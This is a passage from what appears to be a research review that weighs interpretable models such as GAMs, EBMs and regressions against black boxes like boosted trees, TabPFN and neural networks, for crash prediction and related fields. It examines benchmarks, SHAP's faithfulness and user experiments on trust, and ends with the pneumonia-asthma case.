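A benchmark tests the same models on many datasets, and a pooled review averages comparisons that other researchers have published. One faulty regression or lucky split between training and test data therefore distorts the results less than it would in a single crash study. But the results may not hold for an agency whose records differ from the average dataset.

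### Additive models against black boxes

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compares seven kinds of GAM with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, in 68,500 model runs. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) lists the alternatives as linear or logistic regression, single decision trees, three tree ensembles and two neural networks. Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

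That rules out the claim that a black box always performs better, but 20 datasets are too few to measure a small average gap. Ten had yes/no outcomes and ten had numeric ones. If two models were equally good, the first would still have a 17% chance of doing better in at least seven of ten comparisons.

Dimitriadis and colleagues built a GAM with two-input interactions and ranked it against about 30 other models on 300 datasets. Without any tuning, it came 11th for numeric outcomes and seventh for both yes/no and multi-class outcomes. This supports Lou and colleagues' view that few datasets need interactions of three or more inputs. It is weaker evidence about readability, because the model has a term for every pair of inputs, which would mean 1,326 pairs for the Florida crash data.

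They also tested the effect of gaps in the training data. For each of 22 datasets, they removed cases from a region in the middle of the data, trained on the rest and tested on the removed cases. The GAM's R-squared fell less than LightGBM's on 18 datasets. The average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets account for more than half of it, and the median was 0.12. The GAM probably did better because a smooth curve continues across a gap, while a tree ensemble fills it with steps learned at the edges. A GAM would therefore help an agency with few records of, for example, medium-traffic roads with high speed limits. The removed regions were inside the range of the data, so the test does not show what happens on roads busier than any in the records.

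### Differences among readable models

Billa and colleagues ranked 16 interpretable methods, nine for numeric outcomes and seven for yes/no outcomes, on 216 datasets. They included no black-box models, so their results show which interpretable model to choose but not how much accuracy is lost by using one.

On the 137 datasets with numeric outcomes, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) ranked first. The second group contained symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula that fits the data), a GAM built from small neural networks, and a regression with squares and products of the inputs. Ordinary linear regression and single decision trees were in the last group. EBMs and symbolic regression did not differ significantly in R-squared, so a short formula can sometimes predict as well as a set of curves. But symbolic regression did relatively worse on larger datasets, apparently because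 the software produced very short formulas even when the data could support longer ones.

On the 79 datasets with yes/no outcomes, EBMs did slightly better and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods were hard to tell apart. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which method would do best on each dataset from features such as its size, class balance and class overlap. The approach worked for numeric outcomes but not for yes/no ones. This may be partly because a yes/no outcome carries less information per case, which makes real differences between models harder to detect.

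If crash data follow the same pattern, the choice of readable model matters more for crash frequency than for severity. An agency predicting severity would have to try several of these models on its own records.

In *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) predicted the daily number of bicycles passing counters in four cities from weather, public holidays, lockdowns and new cycle lanes. They fitted small, large and tuned versions of each type of model, then ranked all the versions from most to least interpretable, first by type and then by number of parameters.

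Among the readable models, less interpretable ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Each step down the interpretability ranking added about 0.004 to R-squared. Among the black boxes, the correlation was −0.05, so the least interpretable ones were no more accurate than the rest. The black-box correlation was 0.20 when Obster and colleagues counted only tuned models, so the contrast is weaker for models that an analyst would use. Readable boosted models with interactions often predicted better than the black boxes.

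The ranking relies on judgement, since nobody can measure whether a tree with 20 branches is easier to read than a regression with 20 terms. The researchers also split the days at random within each year, so each model had to fill in missing days, which is easier than forecasting the next year.

### Trees, deep networks and EBMs on 51 datasets

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, the most careful general benchmark, by examining 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and keeping 51. They rejected the rest for reasons such as duplication, poor quality, small size or a task that nobody would need to solve. They tried up to 200 settings for most models, and the scores below are for weighted averages of the best versions.

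The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A gap of g points means that the higher-rated model should win 10^(g/400) comparisons for each one it loses. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the error of each dataset's best model was than that of the listed model.

| Model | Elo | Error of the best model compared with this one |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (deep network) | 1569 | 6.4% lower |
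| LightGBM | 1532 | 8.3% lower |
| CatBoost | 1489 | 7.6% lower |
| XGBoost | 1446 | 9.1% lower |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% lower |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% lower |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% lower |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat an EBM on 80% of datasets, and an EBM should beat linear or logistic regression on 90%. The EBM also rates higher than the random forest, which was the most accurate model in the Texas junction study. The regression had no hand-added curves or products of variables, so its rating reflects only straight-line effects.

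Elo counts wins and ignores their size. The scores for six of the datasets show how much the size varies:

| Outcome | Measure | Regression | EBM | LightGBM | TabPFNv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | AUC | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.746 |
| Credit card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | too large |
| Insurance purchase | AUC | 0.736 | 0.761 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Customers leaving | AUC | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.924 |
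| Concrete strength | Error | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.12 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing | Error | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |

On the four outcomes that depend on what people do, the EBM's AUC is within 0.004 of LightGBM's. On wing noise, which wind-tunnel conditions largely determine, the EBM's error is a third higher than LightGBM's. These results fit Rudin's argument that noisy outcomes favour simple models. Crash severity is also noisy, so the gap there is probably small too. But the gap can be larger even when the outcome depends on people. For airline passengers' satisfaction, LightGBM's AUC was 0.995 and the EBM's 0.986, so out of every 1,000 pairs of one satisfied and one unsatisfied passenger, the EBM put 14 in the wrong order and LightGBM five.

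An average of several EBMs is also harder to read than one. Its predictions may not correspond exactly to any single set of curves.

Researchers argued for years about whether deep networks or tree ensembles are better on tabular data. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (2023) compared 19 algorithms on 176 datasets. CatBoost's average rank was 5.5, but its rank on individual datasets ranged from first to 18th, and even a single decision tree ranked first on at least one. In the 2025 benchmark, the leading models, which did not differ significantly from one another, always included both a deep network and a boosted tree ensemble. Erickson and colleagues call the debate a false dichotomy because combining the two gives better predictions than either alone.

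### Tabular foundation models

Since 2025 a newer kind of deep network, the tabular foundation model, has overtaken both on most tables. It learns in advance from a very large number of other tables. TabPFN, the best-known example, learned by predicting missing outcomes in artificially generated tables. To use it, an analyst supplies a table of past crashes with known injuries and a new crash whose injury is unknown. The network processes them together and predicts the injury, with no separate training on crashes.

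The first TabPFN could handle up to 1,000 rows. Version 2, published in January 2025, could handle 10,000 and beat the other models by a large margin on the 33 TabArena datasets within its limits. Later versions raised the limit to 100,000 rows and then to a million. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the developer, Prior Labs, gives the September 2026 version an Elo rating of 1866 on all 51 TabArena datasets, compared with 1404 for tuned LightGBM. That gap implies that TabPFN would win about 93% of comparisons with LightGBM.

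The 2026 tables leave out EBM and logistic regression, but they include LightGBM, which allows a comparison with 2025. In 2025, the best model for each dataset had an error that was on average 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. By September 2026, it was 16.4% lower. LightGBM usually beats both EBM and logistic regression, so the gap between these two readable models and the best black box has widened. Some of the increase may come from picking the best of more models after seeing the results.

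How much the gap has widened depends on the size of the table and the type of test. On datasets with up to 10,000 training rows, TabPFN-3.5 leads LightGBM by 424 points. Between 10,000 and 100,000 rows, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the previous version already led every other model by 100 points. Above that size the advantage disappears. *Beyond IID* (2026) found that tuned conventional models beat the openly available foundation models on large tables and on grouped data, where the test cases come from a group, such as a hospital or country, that is absent from the training data.

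TabPFN-3.5 narrowed those gaps but did not close them. Prior Labs reports that tuned conventional neural networks are still best on large tables, on grouped data, and when the test cases come later than the training cases. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of these networks on grouped data and on later test cases.

The Florida dataset, with 12,563 crashes, is in the size range where foundation models do best on random splits, but they have no clear lead on datasets as large as the British and Texas ones, which have more than 500,000 records each. They have also been weakest on the kind of test a road agency faces when it predicts next year's crashes or crashes in another county.

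TabPFN-3.5 is very hard to interpret because it has 220 million parameters and each prediction depends on all the records the analyst supplies. But it needs almost no tuning, which removes one practical obstacle to using a black box. An agency with little statistical expertise could run it to see how much less accurate its own readable formula is, and keep the formula if the difference is small.

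### Clinical prediction

Medicine has more direct comparisons of interpretable and black-box models than road safety does, because doctors use many logistic regressions and points scores. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression*, collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies and judged 145 to be at low risk of bias. The others had faults such as unsound validation or different inputs for the two models.

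The review measured each gap as a difference in log(AUC/(1 − AUC)). The average difference was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.18) in the comparisons at low risk of bias, and 0.34 in favor of machine learning in those at high risk. If a regression has an AUC of 0.75, a difference of 0.34 gives the machine-learning model an AUC of 0.81. The apparent advantage therefore came entirely from the comparisons at high risk of bias, much as in the civil war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan corrected.

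The confidence interval is too wide to rule out small gains. From a starting AUC of 0.75, the interval is consistent with a true AUC for machine learning anywhere between about 0.71 and 0.78. A gain as small as the Florida forest's lead of less than 0.01 would fall well within that range.

Critics objected that the review separated statistics from machine learning, since many textbooks count logistic regression as both. A more serious limitation is that its "machine learning" category included single classification trees, which are weak, along with random forests and neural networks, so the average understates what the best methods can do. The studies were also small, with a median of 1,250 patients and eight outcome events per candidate input. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014) found that random forests, neural networks and support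 vector machines can need more than ten times as many events per input as logistic regression before their performance is stable. The review is therefore only weak evidence about models built on national databases, though it is good evidence about those built on a few thousand patients.

Results were different in a benchmark outside medicine, *Random forest versus logistic regression* (Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix, 2018), which compared the two methods on 243 datasets. The random forest was more accurate on 69% of them, and its AUC was 0.041 higher on average. Many of the datasets came from fields where linear models fit badly, whereas clinical researchers usually start with a short list of inputs they already know are related to the disease.

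Newer pooled reviews reach different results, largely because they compare different things. Song, Liu and colleagues (2021) pooled 84 models of acute kidney injury from 24 studies. The average AUC was 0.736 for machine learning and 0.748 for logistic regression, but 0.838 for gradient boosting alone. Each average covers different hospitals and patients, so the boosted models may have had easier data. Min-Young Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed predictions of serious complications after treatment for a heart attack and found an AUC of 0.88 for machine learning and 0.79 for conventional risk scores. The conventional scores were mostly older ones, such as GRACE and TIMI, that other researchers had developed on other patients. Yu and colleagues also counted newly fitted logistic regressions as machine learning, so part of the gap comes from comparing new models with old ones rather than black-box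 models with readable ones.

Most of the underlying studies are also weak. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2021) assessed 171 analyses of clinical machine-learning models and rated 87% at high risk of bias. Pooling such studies makes the average more precise but does not remove the bias.

### River floods

The strongest evidence for black boxes in safety forecasting comes from river forecasting. Hydrologists traditionally use conceptual models, which represent a river basin as a few connected stores of water. Rain fills the upper soil store, some of it drains to a lower one, and the overflow runs into the river. An engineer can follow each step but has to adjust the settings for each basin.

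In *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent neural networks on about 30 years of daily records from 531 US basins. They tested each network only on basins left out of its training data, and scored it by Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which has the same formula as R-squared.

| Model | Used the basin's own flow records? | Median score |
|---|---|---|
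| Recurrent network | No | 0.69 |
| Sacramento conceptual model | Yes, 15 years | 0.64 |
| US National Water Model | Only for some basins | 0.58 |

The network was more accurate even though the test favoured the conceptual model, which had 15 years of data from each river it predicted. The network had learned from hundreds of other basins how rain, snow, soil and slope together produce river flow. Training it on only one river would remove most of that benefit.

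Average scores could hide failures in floods, which are rare. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022), Frame, Kratzert and colleagues therefore removed the largest floods from the training data and tested the models on them. The network remained more accurate than both the conceptual model and the National Water Model. Forcing it to conserve water, as the laws of physics require, made its flood predictions slightly worse.

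Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, extended the approach to 5,680 river gauges around the world. Their network's forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead, early enough to evacuate people, were about as reliable as same-day estimates from GloFAS, the leading global physical system.

There is a maximum flow that the networks can predict. The usual design calculates flow as a constant plus a weighted sum of internal values that always lie between −1 and 1, so the prediction can't exceed the constant plus the sum of the weights' absolute values, however much rain falls. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, fed such a network increasingly extreme artificial storms and found that its predicted flow levelled off. A conceptual model has no such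 limit, because once its soil store is full, all further rain runs off.

### Weather

Weather services have long relied on physical models that solve equations for air movement, heat and moisture. These models are too long to check by hand, but each equation has a known meaning. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, replaces the equations with patterns learned from 39 years of past weather. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared it with the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of the 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length tested.

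Networks trained to minimise squared error tend to produce smooth forecasts, which score well but blur storms. GenCast, a later model from the same company, generates many sharp forecasts instead of one average. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, found it better than the European centre's own set of forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. It was also better at predicting extreme heat, extreme wind and the tracks of tropical cyclones. The centre has run its own neural network alongside its physical model since February 2025.

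AI weather models do worse on weather more extreme than anything in their training data. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) tested GraphCast and two other neural networks on heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The European physical model had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when the weather broke a record by a wider margin.

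Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness by removing all strong tropical cyclones from a network's training data. The network then underestimated the strongest storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the network could still forecast some there because it had learned from storms elsewhere. The risk of underestimation is therefore greatest for events that have no precedent anywhere in the data.

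### Why these tasks suit neural networks

These tasks differ from crash prediction largely in the amount of data available. GraphCast describes the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about a million points. It was trained on roughly 57,000 such snapshots, or 13 trillion numbers, each of which is both an input and an outcome to learn from. Physical models helped produce these data by filling the gaps between weather stations and satellites, so GraphCast depends on the kind of model it outperforms. A crash database has one row per crash and no comparable records of drivers who nearly crashed.

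River flow is also much easier to predict than crashes, because rain, snow and soil moisture determine most of it, while a crash can depend on a driver glancing at a phone. Suppose road segments average 0.5 crashes a year with a variance of 0.75, and each segment's count follows a Poisson distribution around its long-run average. Then no model, however complex, could have an R-squared above 1 − 0.5/0.75, or 0.33, which is well below the river network's 0.69.

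Forecasters also find out quickly when they are wrong, because a weather service can check thousands of predictions every day. This makes an unreadable model less risky to adopt. An agency that rebuilds a junction may wait years to learn whether the prediction was right. Engineers also want to know what effect a change such as a wider shoulder would have, while forecasters don't need to predict the effects of changing the weather.

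Real-time crash prediction is the road safety task most like these, because traffic sensors produce dense, continuous readings and operators can check warnings within minutes. But the data contain few crashes; a year of readings in the Orlando study included only 110.

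## Tests of added explanations and experiments with users

An agency that chooses a black box for its accuracy might recover some transparency with an added explanation. Whether this works depends on how well the explanation describes the model and whether people make better decisions when they can see how a model works, both of which researchers have tested.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one crash and a baseline prediction. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the formula for the contribution of input i:

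φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of inputs, S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is the expected prediction given only the values of the inputs in S. In effect, the calculation adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the prediction when input i is added.

With two inputs there are only two orders. Take the earlier model in which the risk of severe injury is 5% on slow, lit roads, 10% on roads that are either fast or unlit, and 40% on roads that are both. If the baseline is a slow, lit road, a crash on a fast, unlit road has these contributions, in percentage points:

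| Order | Speed | Darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Speed first | 5 | 30 |
| Darkness first | 30 | 5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The SHAP values add up to 35 percentage points, the difference between 40% and 5%. Speed alone adds 5 points and darkness alone adds 5, so the other 25 come from the combination. SHAP splits those 25 points equally between the two inputs, and the result doesn't show that they were a joint effect.

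A second model, with no interaction and risks of 5%, 22.5%, 22.5% and 40%, would have the same SHAP values for this crash. But lighting the road would cut the risk by 30 percentage points under the first model and by only 17.5 under the second. Under the first model, an engineer who read the SHAP value as the benefit of a street light would underestimate that benefit by 12.5 points.

An analyst can still find the interaction by comparing crashes, because darkness has a SHAP value of 5 on slow roads and 17.5 on fast ones. Extensions of SHAP also calculate the interaction's contribution separately. But averaging SHAP values can hide an interaction. In the earlier signal-plan example, the plan and the hour each add 5 points to the average risk of 20% when the plan is wrong for the hour, and each subtract 5 when it is right. Each plan is right half the time, so its average contribution is zero.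 A curve drawn through those averages is flat, although the two inputs determine the whole prediction.

SHAP values also depend on how the software fills in inputs it treats as unknown. Suppose a model uses only lighting, and predicts a risk of 5% on lit roads and 25% on unlit ones. Half of all roads are fast, and 80% of the fast roads are unlit, compared with 20% of the slow ones. For a crash on a fast, unlit road, one version of SHAP fills in the missing lighting from all roads, and attributes 0 percentage points of the risk to speed and 10 to darkness. Another version fills it in from other fast roads, and attributes 3 points to speed and 7 to darkness, even though the model doesn't use speed. If a crash paper doesn't name its version, readers can't be sure whether an input with a large SHAP value affects the predictions or is only correlated with one that does.

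### Rudin's objections and the replies

Rudin argues that an added explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box in every case, it would be a readable version of the model, and the agency could discard the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. She prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

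Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network. The map explaining why a photograph might contain a husky can look almost identical to the one explaining why it might contain a flute. Adding an explanation also gives analysts a second model to check when something goes wrong. A black box is also hard to combine with outside knowledge. With a readable formula, an engineer who knows that a school is about to open beside a junction can see whether the formula already includes pedestrian numbers, and adjust the prediction if it does not.

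Rudin's first argument works best against an explanation that stands in for the whole model. It is weaker against SHAP values for a single crash, which always add up to the black box's prediction. But SHAP values do not show what would happen if the agency changed the road. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin that explanations of single predictions can expose patterns that an explanation of the whole model would miss, and recommends testing such methods rather than abandoning them.

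In *SIDEs*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024) argues that a false explanation is not necessarily a bad one. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles do not interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the result. By contrast, a Dutch pollution model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, which put too much of the blame on farms. Sullivan's test is whether a simplification distorts only what makes no difference, and she finds that the leading methods for ranking inputs often fail it. SHAP would fail it in the street-light example, because the agency needs to know about the combination of speed and darkness.

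*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an imperfect explanation can still help a doctor anticipate a model's output, notice its mistakes and justify a decision. It notes that people rely on human experts' explanations even though experts often cannot describe how they reached a judgement. Experiments with users can test whether explanations help in these ways.

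Savulescu, Babic and Cohen raise the possibility that added explanations may not work and that interpretable models may not scale to data such as text and images. The scaling problem matters little for tables of crash data, but more for images from traffic cameras and satellites.

None of these defences covers a supplier that wants to hide something about its model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) shows that the provider of an explanation can steer it in many ways without detection. Sullivan cites researchers who built models to hide the most important input from SHAP and LIME. LIME is a method that fits a simple linear model around each case. An agency that buys a black box would learn more by testing the model's predictions on the agency's own records than by studying the seller's charts.

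### Tests of faithfulness

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested explanations by trying to rebuild the black box from them. They trained four types of black box on 13 datasets. For each input, they averaged its SHAP values across cases where that input had similar values. This gave one curve per input, and they added the curves to predict new cases. Apart from the curves, they fitted only a constant.

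The models rebuilt from SHAP curves accounted for 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, compared with 54% for those rebuilt from LIME explanations. When the researchers shuffled the SHAP curves' values, the rebuilt models did worse than always predicting the average, so the original score reflected the content of the explanations.

They also measured how well each model predicted the real outcomes:

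| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four) | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Curves rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

Selbæk and Hammer think this is some evidence against Rudin's view, because a black box with SHAP keeps the extra accuracy and shows nearly as much as the GAM would. But the table also supports her. The black boxes lead the GAM by 0.017, and Selbæk and Hammer attribute what the SHAP curves miss to interactions. An agency that followed their advice would see almost all of the model except the interactions, which are what it gave up readability to get. The comparison also lacks an explainable boosting machine, which might have captured and displayed many of those interactions.

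The same study casts doubt on some of the scores used to grade explanations. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether each score got worse. Under two scores that favor explanations concentrated on a few inputs, the damaged version did better about two thirds of the time. A SHAP chart in a crash paper may therefore pick out a few clear factors without being faithful.

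### An audit of crash explanations

*Calibrated and Explainable Gradient Boosting for Road Traffic Crash Severity Prediction* (preprint, May 2026) directly checks SHAP on crash data. It uses 7.0 million American records and about a million British ones, and tests the models on data from later periods than the training data. The American "severity" label measures how long a crash disrupted traffic, so the American results are weak evidence about injuries.

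The SHAP values passed the main test of faithfulness, a deletion test. The researchers removed the inputs that the explanation ranked highest, which should worsen predictions more than removing other inputs if the ranking is right. The difference was at least 0.066 however many inputs they removed, above their threshold of 0.05. A summary score over all those steps was only borderline, which the researchers attribute to the model's low area under the precision-recall curve, about 0.13. That figure is roughly the model's average precision, so only about one in eight of its warnings was right. This may be much better than chance for a rare outcome, but it shows that an explanation can be faithful to a model whose warnings are usually wrong.

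The explanations did worse on stability. Adding a little noise to the inputs hardly changed them, but a realistic amount did, mainly in map squares with few recorded crashes. Rural agencies would have the most trouble, because they have few crashes per square and some recorded locations are wrong. Moving a crash slightly on the map could change the reason given for its severity.

The researchers also moved models between the two countries, first unchanged, then with recalibrated probabilities, and finally with full retraining. Patterns in time transferred well, but the models had also memorised places, which was the main obstacle. SHAP can correctly show that location matters to such a model, but that information is of no use in another country. The labels may also contribute to the difficulty, since British severity grades are based on injuries and American ones on delays.

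An explanation that is faithful to one model does not establish which causes are real. SHAP could correctly describe both the random forest and the XGBoost model of Texas junctions and still show opposite effects of a rural location in the two models.

### Do people use a clear model better?

Supporters of simple models often say that people will trust them for good reason, because people can see how the models work. Tests of this claim need to distinguish stated trust, reliance and correct reliance. Stated trust is how confident people say they are in a model, and reliance is how closely their decisions follow it. Correct reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An agency should care most about correct reliance because it determines the quality of decisions.

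Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) report the most careful experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 members of the public online for four experiments and asked them to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw a model with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the weights, and the rest saw only the inputs and the prediction. The models made identical predictions for all but one unusual apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

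In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input model with its weights were much better than the other groups at guessing what their model would predict, by about 0.9 standard deviations, judging from the test statistics. They also said they were slightly more confident in their model than people who saw the eight-input black box, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it any more closely. The extra confidence almost disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

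For ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying the model's estimates exactly.

The researchers then tested whether people could spot a bad prediction. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights corrected this error *less* than people who did not. The table converts the reported test statistics into standard deviations of participants' answers:

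| Experiment | People compared | How much less people corrected the error when they saw the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2. Lower prices | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3. Own estimate first | 802 | No clear difference |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. Warning about the unusual layout | 403 | No difference |

These effects are small to moderate, but they run opposite to the usual claim. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people so much to read that they overlooked the strange layout. The last row supports this, because a one-line warning removed the difference. Writing down an estimate before seeing the model may have helped people in the third experiment for a similar reason, by making them look at the apartment first. Displays with all eight weights led to the worst estimates in the first two experiments, so showing an engineer a long regression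 could be worse than showing no formula.

The experiments tested people who glanced at a formula while judging one case, not analysts with time to study the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the flaw by reading the weights and seeing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. Someone who audits a crash model before an agency adopts it is in the researchers' position, while an engineer working quickly through a list of 50 junctions is closer to the participants' position.

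### School and property workers

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues surveyed people closer to the decisions. They asked 168 school workers about models that predict which students will fail, and 168 property workers about models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one readable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one random forest with or without SHAP.

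Participants first tried to predict a model's output for a given student or house. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference in success between the readable models and the forests. The test results imply that in each survey only 33 people succeeded with one type of model and failed with the other, split 20 to 13. That is too few people to show that the two types are equally easy to predict.

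Next, the participants had to name the input that mattered most to the model overall. The published counts of answers give these success rates:

| Model shown | School workers | Property workers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78% | 39% at most |
| Linear regression | 94% | 85% |
| Random forest | 87% | 63% |
| Random forest with SHAP | 96% | 85% |

Linear regression did about as well as the forest with SHAP, while the decision tree did worst. People who saw the tree often chose the input at the top of the diagram or one at the end of a branch, even though the instructions described which inputs were important. For houses, their answers were split among three inputs, none of which got more than 39%. Averaging over "interpretable models" hides this difference between linear regression and the tree. A tree may be easy to follow and still mislead people about what matters most.

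In both surveys, people rated the readable models as more confusing than the forests. But the forests were not very opaque, because every participant received an overview of how important each input was, and the colour of each row in the display also marked its importance. People who saw a forest "without explanation" therefore had a simple added explanation, and the second task partly tested whether they had read it. Some participants also misunderstood that task and named the input that mattered most for the particular student or house they were shown. The results show that a short summary can be easier to use than a full formula, but not that black boxes are as understandable as simple models.

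Bell and colleagues also found that the best forest or boosted model was right only one percentage point more often than the best readable model in each setting. They report a larger gap for the quarter of houses with the highest predicted chance of exceeding the price threshold, where precision was 0.85 for XGBoost and 0.78 for the best readable model. This gap is doubtful because about a quarter of the houses were above the threshold, so precision and recall within the top quarter should be almost equal, yet XGBoost's recall was 0.77. Measured by recall, XGBoost's lead over the best readable model was three points.

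### Confidence without better decisions

In a more recent study, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Reviewers decided whether each case was risky after seeing a model's risk score, sometimes alone and sometimes with an explanation from one of eight versions of SHAP.

No version clearly improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Three versions in particular raised confidence, with odds ratios between 1.49 and 1.58. If reviewers had felt strongly confident in half of their decisions without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%.

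Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it. Their results fit that warning but do not prove it, because they measured confidence and accuracy rather than how often people accepted a wrong score because of an explanation. The accuracy estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

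*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, which found that people who saw explanations were more likely to accept a model's advice even when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues cite a related finding by Eiband and colleagues that explanations with no real content led people to report about as much trust as genuine ones did.

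The best evidence that added explanations can help users comes from a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, described by Hatherley and colleagues. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with help from a black-box model, and they were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the model also highlighted the areas that had influenced its prediction. Radiologists who saw these highlights were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

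The difference may lie in what the expert can check. A radiologist can check a highlighted patch on an X-ray against the image itself, but a fraud analyst who sees a bar showing that one input added 12 points to a score has nothing further to look at. If this is right, an explanation of a crash prediction would help an engineer most when it points to something visible, such as a bend hidden by trees, and least when it shows that longitude was important. No experiment described here tested this idea on roads.

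An agency could test with its own staff whether a readable model or an added explanation helps engineers catch a model's errors. It would give them a set of sites with known outcomes, including some that the model got badly wrong, and ask for a judgement on each. Some engineers would see a readable model, some a black box with SHAP, and some only the prediction. The agency would learn more by counting how often each group correctly overruled the model than by asking which display the engineers trusted.

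## Case reports and models in use

Some hospitals and police forces have had to decide whether to rely on a model they could not interpret. Their experience reveals problems that tests on stored records miss, because a model in use changes how people act. But such cases usually become known because something unusual happened, so although they show how a failure can occur, they do not show how common it is.

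### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, the Cost-Effective HealthCare research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose the regression because they considered the network too risky for real patients.

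The reason was that another model, made of if-then rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-person account of the project, says the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If a hospital used the pattern to send these patients home, they would lose the care that had kept their death rate low.

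An ordinary accuracy test would not catch this. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated on hospital records, including those held back for testing. A model that gives them a 20% risk would score worse, but it would be safer to use when deciding whom to send home.

The team knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed removing. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the weight and set it to zero or a positive number.

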